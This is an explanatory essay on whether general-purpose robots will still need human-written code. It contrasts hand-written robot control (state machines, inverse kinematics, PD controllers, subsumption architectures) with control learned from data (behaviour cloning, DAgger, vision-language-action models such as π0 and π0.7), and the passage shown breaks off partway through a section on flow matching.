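# Will future AI still depend on code written by people? Learned control and the prospect of general-purpose robots

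## The claim and the terms it uses

A robot is a machine that moves under the control of a computer, and it needs a rule that determines which motors turn, how far and when. For most robots now in use, engineers wrote that rule in advance for one task in one place. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) give the typical example of a FANUC arm that welds the same joint on thousands of car frames. Each frame arrives in the same position, so the engineer can program the whole motion beforehand.

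Engineers cannot prepare in this way for a kitchen in a stranger's house. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence took two-armed robots on wheels into three homes that had not been used in their training, and gave them short instructions such as "place the dishes in the sink". No engineer had recorded where the sink was, which dishes stood on the counter or which to pick up first, so nobody could have written out the robots' motions in advance.

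Robots like the welding arm are still by far the more common kind. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Rivière and Denain write that the large majority of them follow scripts or are teleoperated, meaning that a person controls them remotely. Many researchers and companies nonetheless believe that robotics is moving toward machines like the kitchen robot, and that advanced AI will remove the need for people to write a robot's code.

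### An argument in four steps

This claim contains four assertions, and a reader can accept the early ones but reject the later ones.

1. A robot's control can come from training on data, or from a program that an AI system writes, instead of from a human programmer. The relevant evidence is an inventory of working systems: which parts came from training or from a machine, and which code, goals and limits people still supplied.
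2. Control obtained in this way works in cases that nobody prepared it for. Trials with homes, objects and tasks absent from the training data bear on this, as do measurements of how success changes when the training data grow.
3. The success extends from short chores to open-ended work, meaning work whose tasks and conditions nobody lists in advance. Records of paid work matter most here: how often robots fail, how fast they go, what they cost and how often a person has to step in.
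4. All of this will happen soon. Forecasts bear on the date, and so does the record of earlier forecasts.

The move from chores to open-ended work is easy to overlook. Most of the trials that Black and colleagues scored in real homes lasted two to five minutes. Much household and factory work is long-horizon, meaning it has many dependent steps and lasts from minutes to hours. If a robot completes each step 95% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes, it will complete twenty steps in a row only about 36% of the time. A general-purpose robot is one that people can give a wide range of ordinary physical tasks without engineering or data collection for each. Such a robot would need either a much higher success rate per step or a good way of recovering from mistakes.

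Companies make the claim most boldly. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* says its humanoid gained a new skill with "no new algorithms, no special-case engineering, just new data", and a 2026 feature in the Hindustan Times quotes Elon Musk on the "amazing abundance" he says such machines will bring. The best-known doubter is Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who co-founded the vacuum maker iRobot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that the money now going into training humanoids will not make them dexterous. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that he calls Musk's vision "pure fantasy thinking". Falkoff (2025), an investor in the field, writes in *When will we get the ChatGPT of robotics?* that he expects learned and classical control to coexist for some time.

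### Programs, networks and controllers

A program is a set of explicit instructions that a computer carries out. A simple one might make a robot move its gripper to a fixed point, close it and lift when a sensor on the conveyor belt detects a part. If the part lies ten centimetres to the left of that point, the robot fails to pick it up unless the programmer thought of that case. A robot runs on hand-written control if people have specified in its program what it does in each situation it may meet.

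A neural network is also a program, but almost all of its content is numbers called weights. An image enters as a list of pixel values. The computer multiplies these by weights, sets negative results to zero, and repeats both steps through many layers to produce a final list of numbers. Andrej Karpathy points out in *Software 2.0* that people cannot sensibly write such a program by hand, since a typical network has millions of weights. Recent robot models have billions of weights.

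Training sets the network's weights. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over many examples. In robotics, the examples are often demonstrations, which are recordings of a task as a person does it. *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an interview in Scientific American, describes the usual routine, in which somebody teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times and engineers train a model on the recordings.

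A language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. This training can produce abilities that developers did not target individually. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* reports that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion weights, could translate and answer trivia questions without specific training for either. Models like GPT-3 are foundation models, which developers first train on broad data and then adapt to particular uses. Developers often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data from one task, place or robot.

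Robot foundation models follow the same recipe. The best-known type is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot actions. Google introduced the type in 2023 with RT-2. According to Understanding AI, Google's software sent the model a camera image and an instruction, and the model returned a short string of numbers that the robot treated as a position, an angle and an opening width for its gripper. The arm moved a few inches, and the cycle repeated with a new image. Other developers start from a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's surroundings will look like after an action, and derive the actions from the prediction.

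The general word for what all these systems provide is a policy: the rule, written or learned, that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, write it as

$$\pi(a \mid o^n, l)$$

where *o* stands for the robot's observations (*n* of them, at least one), *l* for the instruction in words, and π for the probability of each possible action *a*. Nothing in the formula depends on where the rule came from. A hand-written program usually gives one action a probability of one, while a learned policy, which sits in the weights of a network, may spread the probability over several.

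Policies seldom drive the motors directly. The policy that Black and colleagues trained sets target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and target speeds for the wheels, fifty times a second. A low-level controller, which runs in a fast loop, turns these targets into motor currents. Their robots use a standard type called a proportional-derivative (PD) controller. It pushes a joint harder the farther the joint is from its target, and eases the push when the gap is closing fast, so that the arm does not overshoot. Engineers worked out that formula long before anyone trained neural networks to do household tasks. The robots had no other hand-written layer for planning paths or detecting collisions.

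### Three origins of control logic

The logic that selects a robot's actions can originate in three ways: a person writes it, training sets it, or a model writes it.

When a person writes a program, each line narrows down what the machine will do, and the person can in principle say why the line is there. When people train a network instead, they state a goal, supply examples and choose the network's rough shape, and a computer then searches for weights that meet the goal. *Software 2.0* argues that training is likely to spread because, for many problems, collecting examples of good behaviour is much easier than writing down the rule that produces it. A programmer fixes a fault by editing the code, whereas a team with a trained network adds more examples of the case that went wrong and trains again. The essay acknowledges that people may have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand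 and a 99% accurate one they do not.

A model can also write the control logic as ordinary code. Someone describes the task, a language model writes a program, and the robot runs it as it would run one written by a person. People can read and change this code, which they can't usefully do with weights. It is hard to say how far industry has adopted this approach. Koetsier (2026), in *Nvidia-Backed Robot Platform Says AI Wrote 80% Of Its Code*, reports a figure that the start-up General Robotics gave for itself, and it measures AI's share of the platform's code rather than its share of the logic that selects a robot's movements.

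A language model that writes a robot's program is different from one that controls the robot directly. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tried direct control with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a two-armed robot. This requires a harness, the software that gives the model tools, passes it observations and carries out its commands. Direct control produces no new program. The policy is in the model's weights and so comes from training, even though OpenAI did not design Astra to act in the physical world, according to the Hindustan Times.

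Many systems combine parts with different origins. The kitchen robots combine a trained policy with a PD formula that people wrote, and Anthropic has tested language models as supervisors that accept or overrule the motions a VLA proposes. So the question "does this robot depend on human code?" has a yes-or-no answer for each part, but rarely for the whole machine. Whether the goals and examples that people supply also count as dependence is a separate question, which comes from the old objection that machines do only what people tell them to do.

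### Five kinds of novelty

Generalisation means success in cases that differ from the training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which announced the kitchen robots, describes generalisation, rather than agility or dexterity, as the biggest challenge in robotics. But a case can differ from the training data in several ways, and success with one kind of difference does not show that the robot will succeed with another. For example, a robot that has learned to put a carrot on a plate might manage the same task with a different vegetable but fail in a different kitchen.

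| What is new | Example | What the robot has to do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The carrot lies at the other end of the counter | Aim a familiar motion somewhere else |
| Object | A zucchini replaces the carrot | Grip another shape, weight and surface |
| Place | The carrot and plate are in another family's kitchen | Cope with other lighting, clutter and counter heights |
| Task | The instruction is to rotate the carrot | Make a motion that its training for this task did not contain |
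| Robot body | The same policy runs a different arm or hand | Reach the same result through other joints |

Gao and colleagues divide the field more finely, into 22 kinds of change, which they sort by whether each alters the images the robot receives, the wording of the instruction, or the actions an expert would take. A plate of another colour alters only the images, and a policy can cope by ignoring colour. A carrot in another spot alters both the images and the right actions. Their survey of earlier work shows that the word "generalises" conveys little on its own. DROID, a collection of robot recordings, and VLABench, a set of test tasks, share none of the seventeen kinds of change that the survey compares.

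Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids had done chores "zero-shot" in thirty unfamiliar homes. Zero-shot means attempted without any training data from the place, object or task being tested, and it matters a great deal which of these is meant. Market Business News notes that the robots had already been trained on these chores elsewhere. Working in new homes is still a real test because, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out, beds differ in height and towels differ in size and material from one house to the next.

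An object can be more or less new to a robot. Black and colleagues scored unfamiliar items from familiar categories, such as a new cup, separately from items in categories missing from the training data.

Task novelty is the hardest kind to establish. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes how π0.7, a later Physical Intelligence model, had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The developers had found only two episodes in their own data in which a robot closes an air fryer, and took the task as a sign that the model recombines skills. But they had also trained the model on a public dataset in which a different robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence calls those recordings "quite different", but concedes that with so large a dataset nobody can be certain which tasks are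 new. It is easier to verify that a robot body is new, since engineers know which machines they collected data on. The developers also had π0.7 fold T-shirts with an industrial arm for which they had no folding data.

### Repetitive work and easy work

How hard a task is for a robot depends much more on how much conditions change between repetitions, and on how precise the movement must be, than on how often the task is repeated. The fact that robots took over repetitive jobs first therefore doesn't reliably show that repetitive jobs are easy for them.

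Welding a car frame is repetitive and, in a well-designed factory, easy for a robot. Plugging cables into battery packs is just as repetitive, but the cables twist and sag differently each time. Rivière and Denain describe such cables as notoriously difficult for robots, so they find it notable that the battery maker CATL has put humanoids on the job. The precision a task needs can matter more than its variety. A delivery robot meets a different street scene every minute but can stray ten centimetres from its line without harm, while a robot hand reaching for a glass fails if it misses by that much.

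How easy a task is for people is not a reliable guide to how easy it is for a robot either. Tidying a living room takes a person no special skill, but Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* calls it "incredibly difficult" for a robot, because objects lie scattered unpredictably, furniture leaves narrow paths, and pillows and towels change shape in the hand. A factory owner can redesign the building around the robot and keep it that way, whereas a household keeps bringing in new objects, such as pots, that the robot must handle.

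The Hindustan Times observes that building a robot that does a task once is much easier than building one that does it hundreds of times a day for years. A robot that succeeds 99 times in 100 looks faultless in a short video, but would fail about five times a day if it repeated the task 500 times.

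## How hand-written robot control works and where it fails

Most new industrial robots do simple handling work. Factories installed 59% of their new robots in 2025 to handle parts or tend machines, and 16% to weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. A pick-and-place cell, in which an arm picks up a part and puts it down somewhere else, is therefore a fair example of hand-written control. Its program is also short enough to follow from the sensor to the motor.

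In the robot cell used as an example here, a conveyor pushes identical blocks one at a time against a metal stop, and an arm moves each block into a tray. Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Robotic Manipulation* (2020), set nearly the same problem with a foam block of 7.5 by 5 by 5 centimetres and a two-fingered gripper that opens to 10.7 centimetres.

### From the sensor to the motor

The cell needs a list of positions for the hand. In a factory, a technician usually drives the arm to each position with a handheld panel, saves it, and then tests the list by stepping the arm through it slowly. Tedrake instead computes seven positions from where the block is: above the block, at the block, above it again, a point clear of obstacles, above the destination, at the destination, and above it again. To grasp the block, the hand moves in a straight line until its reference point goes from 20 centimetres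 away from the block to 11, so the fingers pass down either side without knocking the block over.

A state machine puts the moves in order. This is a program that is always in one of a few named states and goes to another when a stated condition holds. For this cell it could read:

```
WAIT:   when the part sensor switches on, go to PICK
PICK:   move above block; move to block; close gripper
        if the fingers stop about 5 cm apart, go to PLACE
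        otherwise go to FAULT
PLACE:  lift; move above tray; lower; open gripper; lift
        go to WAIT
FAULT:  stop the arm, light the lamp, wait for an operator
```

The engineer who builds the cell writes this part and tests it by triggering each branch, for instance by pulling a block away just before the fingers close. TU Delft's *Behaviour design* teaches the same pattern for a picking robot, with steps for detecting the object, computing a grasp, moving, grasping and retreating. According to slides from ShanghaiTech University (2025), the intelligence of such a program lies in its structure, which comes from a programmer who understands the problem. For example, the program checks the fingers because an engineer knew that grasps sometimes miss.

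The positions describe where the hand should be, but the motors turn joints. Inverse kinematics is the calculation that gets from one to the other. Take an arm that moves in a flat plane and has two links of lengths *L*₁ and *L*₂. To bring its tip to the point (*x*, *y*), the first joint must turn to the angle θ₁ and the second must bend by θ₂:

$$\cos\theta_2=\frac{x^2+y^2-L_1^2-L_2^2}{2L_1L_2}$$

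$$\theta_1=\operatorname{atan2}(y,\,x)-\operatorname{atan2}(L_2\sin\theta_2,\;L_1+L_2\cos\theta_2)$$

The first line applies the law of cosines to the triangle formed by the two links and the line from shoulder to tip. The function atan2 takes a point's coordinates, vertical first, and gives the point's direction from the origin.

A Columbia University lecture works through an example in which both links have length 1 and the target is at (0.707, 1.707). Here *x*² + *y*² is 3.414, so cos θ₂ is 0.707 and θ₂ is either 45° or −45°. The target lies in the direction 67.5°, and the second term of the formula is 22.5° or −22.5°, so θ₁ is 45° when θ₂ is 45°, and 90° when θ₂ is −45°. Both pairs of angles put the tip on the same point, with the elbow on opposite sides.

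Northwestern University's *Inverse Kinematics of Open Chains* explains that this arm has two solutions for any target inside its reach, one at the edge and none beyond. For many arms with more joints, no formula gives the joint angles directly, so the software starts from a guess and improves it step by step. The robot's manufacturer normally writes this code. An engineer can easily test it by putting the resulting angles into the much simpler forward calculation and checking whether the hand reaches the target.

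When a robot arm is almost fully extended, moving the hand at even a modest speed can require enormous speeds at the joints. Tedrake warns that his robot would then cut each joint's speed to its own limit separately, which could send the hand far off course. He adds that anyone who makes a big industrial arm reach into a small kitchen sink all day will spend a lot of time avoiding such postures.

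The arm also needs a path between positions. Nothing stands in the way in this cell, so the engineer can use straight lines and set a cautious speed. Tedrake allows ten seconds per metre, plus two seconds for the final descent and two for closing the fingers. When obstacles vary, planning software must search for a path. Slides from the University of Washington (2025) describe the standard sequence. Cameras supply images, software generates possible grasps, inverse kinematics turns them into joint angles, and the computer discards any posture that would hit something. It then uses a rapidly exploring random tree to search for a path to one of the remaining postures. This method picks arm postures at random, takes a small step toward each from the nearest posture it has already reached, and keeps the step if the arm would touch nothing. Specialists write these planners and test them in simulation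 on many layouts of obstacles.

The finished path gives each joint a desired angle θ_d at every instant. The proportional-derivative controller, which the kitchen robots of the introduction also use, computes the torque τ for the motor from the actual angle θ:

$$\tau=K_p(\theta_d-\theta)+K_d(\dot\theta_d-\dot\theta)$$

A dot marks a speed, and an engineer chooses the numbers *K*p and *K*d. If *K*p is 200 and *K*d is 20, with torque in newton-metres and angles in radians, a motionless joint that is 0.1 radians (about 6°) short of a fixed target receives a torque of 20 newton-metres. If the joint is moving toward the target at 0.5 radians per second, the second term reduces that torque by 10 newton-metres.

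Engineers correct the law by hand because it lets the arm sag under its own weight. If the arm's weight pulls on the joint with 10 newton-metres, the joint comes to rest 0.05 radians below its target, because the first term produces enough torque to hold the arm up only at that point. At the end of a one-metre arm, the error is five centimetres. Manufacturers therefore add a term that cancels the computed weight. They tune the numbers by commanding a sudden small move and measuring how far the joint overshoots and how long it takes to settle.

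### Why factories suit their robots

Once set up, such a cell works very well. A typical small industrial arm returns to a taught position within a few hundredths of a millimetre. The controller evaluates only a few short formulas, so a cheap processor can run it about a thousand times a second. Engineers can spend weeks trimming tenths of a second from a motion that the robot will repeat for years. Faults are also easy to trace. If the cell stops in PICK with the fingers fully closed, the block was missing or out of place, and the engineer knows which sensor and line of the program to check. This is one reason safety rules favour written code.

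The robots have also become affordable. General Motors put the first industrial robot, the Unimate, to work in 1961. Thirty years later, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the best robots cost as much as houses and had only a few profitable uses, such as spot welding and spray painting cars. The International Federation of Robotics now values a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion (*Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*). At 540,000 to just over 600,000 new robots a year, that is roughly $30,000 each, though a working cell also needs fixtures, fencing and engineers' time.

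Conventional automation is still growing fast. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the number of robots in factories grew by 9% in 2025 and is more than double what it was seven years earlier. China accounted for 59% of the year's new robots. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. It expects AI and easier programming to create new uses, so some of these robots will probably run on more than hand-written code. Employees still far outnumber robots. According to Demaitre's *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (2026), there were 267 robots per 10,000 employees in Western Europe in 2024 (about one for every 37 people), 204 in North America and 131 in Asia.

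The International Federation of Robotics (2026) defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three programmable axes. Such an arm can do many jobs, and only its program and the work cell around it limit it to one.

Much of that cell is set up so that the program needs less code. The metal stop puts every block in the same place, so the program needs no camera. A fence keeps people out, so the program doesn't have to detect them. The supplier guarantees the block's width, so the program can check the grasp against one number. All of this costs money, but a cell that handles a block every ten seconds around the clock handles more than three million a year. If the fixtures cost $100,000, they add about three cents to each block in the first year. A household that loads its dishwasher once a day could spread that cost over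 only 365 loads a year.

### What happens when the task changes

Suppose the factory takes away the metal stop, and the blocks arrive at any angle. The hand's positions must now depend on where the block is. Tedrake's program already handles this, because it computes every grasp relative to the block and turns the gripper with the arm's last joint. But his exercise starts from a perfect measurement of the block's position and a promise that the block lies flat. With a real camera and no promise, the engineer has to add something like this:

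```
LOCATE: take an image
        if it shows no block, wait and take another
        if two blocks touch, go to SEPARATE
        if the block stands on end, use the END grasp
        if the wrist cannot turn that far, grasp from the other side
```

Each line needs its own test, and SEPARATE is a new program in itself.

A new part changes the numbers that the old one fixed: the height of the grasp, the width at which the fingers should stop, the weight that the controller cancels. For a few parts an engineer can store a table. For unknown parts, hand-written code can use a general rule, and this is the best answer to anyone who thinks such code can only handle objects that somebody has listed. Tedrake's rule for picking unfamiliar objects from a bin starts with three depth cameras, which measure the distance to thousands of points. Software merges these into one cloud of points, estimates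 which way the surface faces at each of them, and gives every candidate grasp a cost:

$$\text{cost}=-\sum_i n_i^2+\alpha t$$

The sum covers the points between the fingers, and *n*ᵢ is close to 1 or −1 where the surface squarely faces a finger. Gripping two flat, parallel sides therefore gives a low cost. The second term raises the cost as the hand's tilt from vertical, *t*, increases, with a weight α that Tedrake chose. Any grasp that would hit the bin or another object has infinite cost. Finding the best grasp exactly is extremely hard, so most such programs try many random candidates and keep a good one.

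The rule contains no list of objects, but it uses only shape. The points don't show how heavy an object is or how its weight is distributed, so a hammer held by the end of its handle may swing round in the fingers.

A soft bag does not keep its shape. Tedrake's first program depends on an object staying still relative to the gripper once the fingers have closed. A bag of rice sags, its contents run to one end, and the width between the fingers no longer shows whether the grasp succeeded. The engineer may have to give up gripping altogether. Bennewitz, Dengler and Menon teach in *Object Manipulation* that whether a robot should grasp, suck or push depends on whether the object is rigid, deformable or delicate, and on how cluttered the space is. Somebody must then write a test to tell these cases apart, and a separate program for each.

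If the bag is in a cluttered drawer, the robot has to open the drawer, which may stick. The program may rule out every grasp because other objects are in the way, and it must then choose something to push aside and where to push it. The standard sequence in the University of Washington slides settles on one grasp before searching for a path, which, according to the slides, leaves many chances for failure among dense obstacles.

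Objects in a drawer also touch one another. University of Illinois' *Advanced Topics in Planning* describes how the behaviour of robot and object changes abruptly whenever a contact forms or breaks. For example, a loose object can start to move with the hand once the two touch. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and if each pair can either touch or not, there are about 35 trillion patterns of contact. Most are physically impossible or don't affect the task, but nobody could check them all to find the ones that matter.

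Better software tools help with part of this. NVIDIA's *Manipulation Orchestration*, the documentation of a product that competes with state machines, points out that the number of transitions between states often grows combinatorially. It recommends behaviour trees, which assemble a task from reusable pieces with their own recovery steps and usually grow roughly in proportion to the number of pieces. *KiloBot* (2024) addresses the problem of scale. It argues that Python scripts are feasible for a handful of camera-guided arms but unmanageable for more than 10,000 workstations at over 2,000 customers' sites. It proposes a special language with a graphical editor, used mostly by machine operators without coding experience. Both tools make it easier to add a case, but a person still has to think of it.

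The AI pioneer John McCarthy argued that no list of such cases can ever be complete, a difficulty known as the qualification problem. A rowboat can cross a river only if it has oars, they are unbroken and they fit the rowlocks, and anyone can always think of another condition. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, discusses an attempt to avoid this problem by listing every state a robot can be in and computing the right action for each beforehand. He accepts that clever encoding makes this workable in some restricted settings. But a robot often cannot determine which state it is in, especially after something unexpected happens, and the list ignores what happened earlier, which is often useful.

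Gat advises writing programs that reliably detect failure, since programs that never fail are impossible on real robots. The cell's FAULT state does this, with one branch covering every unforeseen problem that the program detects. An endless list of cases is therefore harmless in a factory where surprises are rare and an operator is close by. In a home, surprises are common and the only operator is the owner. Moravec imagined a household robot that follows a program of the form "Do step A, then B" and bangs its elbow while chopping beef in a particular kitchen. The owner would have to find it another place to work or beg the software company for a fix.

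### Moravec's paradox

Early researchers did not expect physical tasks like chopping beef to be harder than reasoning. According to Moravec, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their reasoning programs already performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two computers that played chess at the level of the world's top hundred players, but the only robot available to move the pieces was complex and unreliable. Moravec concluded that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", an observation now known as Moravec's paradox.

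Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Survival has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have become efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it. They didn't notice because, before computers, they had nothing to compare themselves with. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world. The second figure is very rough, since he extrapolated from the circuitry of the retina to the whole brain.

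Computers have since become vastly faster, which removes part of the difficulty, but a programmer still can't code a rule that nobody can state. People learn chess from explicit rules and can write those rules down, but hardly anyone can explain how their fingers find the edge of a towel in a pile of laundry. The paradox is therefore a strong argument against writing household skills by hand, but a much weaker one against machines that acquire them in some other way, such as learning from data.

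### Robots without a central plan

In the 1980s, some roboticists blamed planning for robots' failures. The usual control program built a model of the world from sensor readings, computed a plan from the model, and carried out the plan. According to Gat, who worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, planning took so long that the world could change in the meantime. If one step turned out differently than expected, the robot still carried out the remaining steps, even though they no longer fit the situation. He calls one result "running researcher syndrome", after the people who had to chase a robot to press its emergency stop.

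In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) replaced the central plan with a program built in layers, each a complete way of behaving. The lowest kept the robot from touching things, the next made it wander, and the one above that made it head for distant places that looked reachable. A higher layer could override a lower one's signals, but the lower one kept running, so the robot still avoided obstacles if the higher layer produced nothing useful in time. Factories build special environments for their robots, but Brooks refused to do this for his.

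Each layer consisted of small state machines, and Brooks printed the code of one called Avoid. It treats each point the sonar detects as the source of a repelling force that weakens with the square of the distance. It adds these forces to a force in the direction the robot is supposed to go and, if the total is large enough, moves the robot in the direction of the combined force. Like Tedrake's grasping rule, Avoid doesn't list specific cases, so it can cover countless arrangements of furniture. Brooks contrasted his approach with an earlier control language whose users had to write a special handler for each plausible unexpected condition.

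The robots moved through rooms far faster than those that planned, but they were less successful at handling objects. The most ambitious machine of this type, Herbert, had to find and fetch soda cans in an office, and Gat found no record that it ever completed the whole task flawlessly. He also quotes a critic who had used the method and found that even small changes to a low-level behaviour could mean redesigning the entire controller. Gat had designed a rival system, so he was not a neutral judge, but he grants that Herbert attempted much more than the robots he compares it with. One of those, a small machine called Tooth, collected styrofoam cups and carried them to a light. It ran dozens of trials without failing, but its builders had to rewrite its program to give it another task.

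Gat and others responded with systems in three layers: a slow planner, a fast controller, and between them a sequencer that chose which behaviour the controller should run. This let people change a robot's task without starting again. But the controller usually drew on a library of behaviours that people had written by hand, such as following a wall or passing through a doorway. A robot with those two behaviours could go to a new room without new code, but it could not fold a towel until somebody wrote a behaviour for that.

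## How a robot's control is learned from data

Behaviour cloning trains a network on demonstrations, such as people folding towels with a robot's arms, so that it outputs what people did in each situation. People can demonstrate how to fold a towel even if they can't explain it, and nobody has to program the behaviour, but the method requires a great many demonstrations.

### Copying what people did

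A demonstration amounts to a long table. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. For this model, each row holds images from up to four cameras, the angles of the robot's joints, and the command sent to the joints at that moment. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers for each command. At 50 rows a second, one minute of work fills 3,000 rows. People also attach an instruction in words, such as "clean the kitchen", and label shorter stretches, such as "open the fridge door".

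Training then searches for weights θ that make the recorded actions probable, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,l)\right]$$

Here *o*, *l* and *a* are the observations, instruction and action in one row, and E is the average over all rows. A row contributes 0.69 to the average if the policy gives the person's action a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

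Training produces a policy that can run on the robot by itself. But the loss measures only how closely the network matches what people did, including their hesitations and fumbles, not whether the towel ended up folded. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy that learns only in this way can at best do as well as its demonstrations.

People also do the same task in different ways. Suppose a cup stands between the hand and its target, and half the demonstrators pass it on the left and half on the right. A network trained to output a single motion with the least squared error will output the average of the two, which runs straight into the cup. The policy therefore has to represent several possible actions and their probabilities, and much of the design of recent models serves this purpose.

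Most recent policies predict a short series of future commands, called a chunk, instead of one command at a time. In π0.7 a chunk has 50 commands, or one second of motion on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them and then switches to a newer chunk. Chunks make the motion smoother and give a large network time to compute, but they also make the robot react late to surprises. If a glass starts to tip just after the cameras take their images, the arm first continues the old motion. Ai and colleagues simulate delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training so that each new chunk continues smoothly from the motion already under way.

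### Compounding error

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed the best-known weakness of behaviour cloning in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). The network trains only on situations that a competent person got into. A small mistake can take the robot slightly outside those situations, where it is more likely to make another, and the mistakes can build up until the robot reaches a situation that no demonstration covers.

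Their bound makes this exact. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator visits. The policy's expected total cost then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most

$$\varepsilon T^2$$

One factor of *T* comes from the robot's *T* chances to make its first mistake, and the other from the worst case, in which that mistake causes errors at every remaining step.

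For a policy that errs once in a thousand steps (ε = 0.001) on a 100-step task, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10 failed steps, a tenth of the total. Directly counting the worst case, in which every step after a mistake also fails, gives about half as many. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the task is roughly 0.1, and a mistake at a random point spoils about 50 steps on average, so the expected number of failed steps is about 5. If the task is ten times as long, the bound rises a hundredfold to 1,000, which is every step in the task.

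A person can reduce this cost by correcting the learner on its own mistakes. In DAgger, a method that Ross and Bagnell published with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011, the learned policy runs first, a person supplies the right action for the situations it reached, and the network trains again on the old and new data together. The error rate ε then applies to the situations that the robot actually meets, and the extra cost is on the order of ε*T* times the number of steps needed to repair one mistake. In the example, ε*T* is 0.1, so if a repair takes five steps, the extra cost is 0.5.

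Real robots usually do better than the worst case, since many small errors are harmless. Developers also make sure that their data contain recoveries from mistakes. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes the predecessor of the kitchen robots' model, which was trained first on a broad collection of uneven quality and then on carefully chosen demonstrations. The chosen demonstrations contain few mistakes, so the network must learn from the broader collection how to recover from them. For the model π\*0.6, Amin and colleagues used a variant of DAgger in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong.

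### Inside a vision-language-action model

No collection of robot recordings covers every object a household might contain, but the text and images on the web come much closer. The idea behind VLAs is to "transfer web knowledge to robotic control", as the subtitle of Google's *RT-2* (2023) puts it. For example, the model could follow an instruction to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. It used what it had learned from the web to pick out her picture and what it had learned from robot data to move the can.

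RT-2 produced its actions as if they were text. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and software can turn a movement into tokens by dividing its range into bins. With 256 bins, a hand that can move 20 centimetres in one direction moves in steps of about 0.8 millimetres. This method is slow because the model writes its tokens one after another. A chunk of 50 commands with 14 numbers each would take 700 tokens. Black and colleagues (2024) found that OpenVLA, a later open model that also writes actions as tokens but does not produce commands in chunks, struggled with tasks such as folding shirts and clearing tables.

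π0 splits the work between two networks. The backbone, a vision-language model with three billion weights that Google had already trained on images and text, processes the camera images and the instruction. A new network of 300 million weights, called the action expert, produces the motion. π0.7 keeps this design, with a backbone of four billion weights and an action expert of 860 million.

In π0.7, software first shrinks every camera image to 448 by 448 pixels. The front part of the backbone then turns the image into tokens, which here are lists of numbers that describe what it shows. Frames from the past few seconds, spaced one second apart, serve as a short memory. The words of the instruction and the joint angles also become tokens. In each layer of the backbone, a token's numbers change in response to those of other tokens. Image tokens affect word tokens, which lets the network connect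 "fridge door" with the part of the image that shows it, but word tokens do not affect image tokens. The action expert has 50 tokens, one for each command in the chunk, and their numbers depend on one another and on the backbone's results.

Ai and colleagues also trained π0.7 on clumsy and failed episodes, which ordinary behaviour cloning would copy. People scored episodes for quality from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes, and the model received these labels and the episode's length as part of its input. When the robot is working, the input is always set to quality 5, no mistakes, and a duration shorter than 85% of the recorded episodes. The network can learn from a failed episode how objects behave in awkward positions without repeating the failure. A version trained without the labels did worse at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, mainly because it completed fewer tasks per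 hour.

Training the two networks together could damage what the backbone learned from the web, because the expert starts with random weights and its early corrections flow back into the backbone. π0.7 blocks these corrections from reaching the backbone. The backbone instead learns from robot data by predicting actions as tokens, much as RT-2 did, while the expert learns by a method called flow matching.

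### Turning noise into a motion

Flow matching trains a network to turn random numbers into a plausible motion, a little at a time. The software takes a recorded chunk *a*, draws a chunk of random noise *z*, and mixes the two in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

$$a_\tau=(1-\tau)\,z+\tau a$$

The expert receives the mixture and has to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded chunk, *a* − *z*. Its loss is the squared error of this prediction:

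$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(a_\tau,\tau,o,l)-(a-z)\rVert^2$$

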